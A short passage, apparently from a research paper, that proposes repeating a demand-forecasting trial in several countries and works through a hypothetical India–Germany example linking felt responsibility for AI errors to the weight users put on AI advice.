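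A stronger test would randomly assign who answers for an AI's errors within each of several countries. The registered demand-forecasting trial described earlier has a suitable design, and researchers could repeat it abroad. Suppose that making a separate team answerable for the AI's errors lowered users' ratings of their own responsibility by two points in both India and Germany, and raised the weight they put on its advice by 0.10. If Indians normally felt one point less responsible than Germans, that would explain a difference in weight of about 0.05, assuming that the treatment worked only through felt responsibility and that each point had the same effect. If Indians put 0.20 more weight on the advice than Germans, three-quarters of the difference would need another explanation, such as better experiences with AI or less confidence in their own forecasts.
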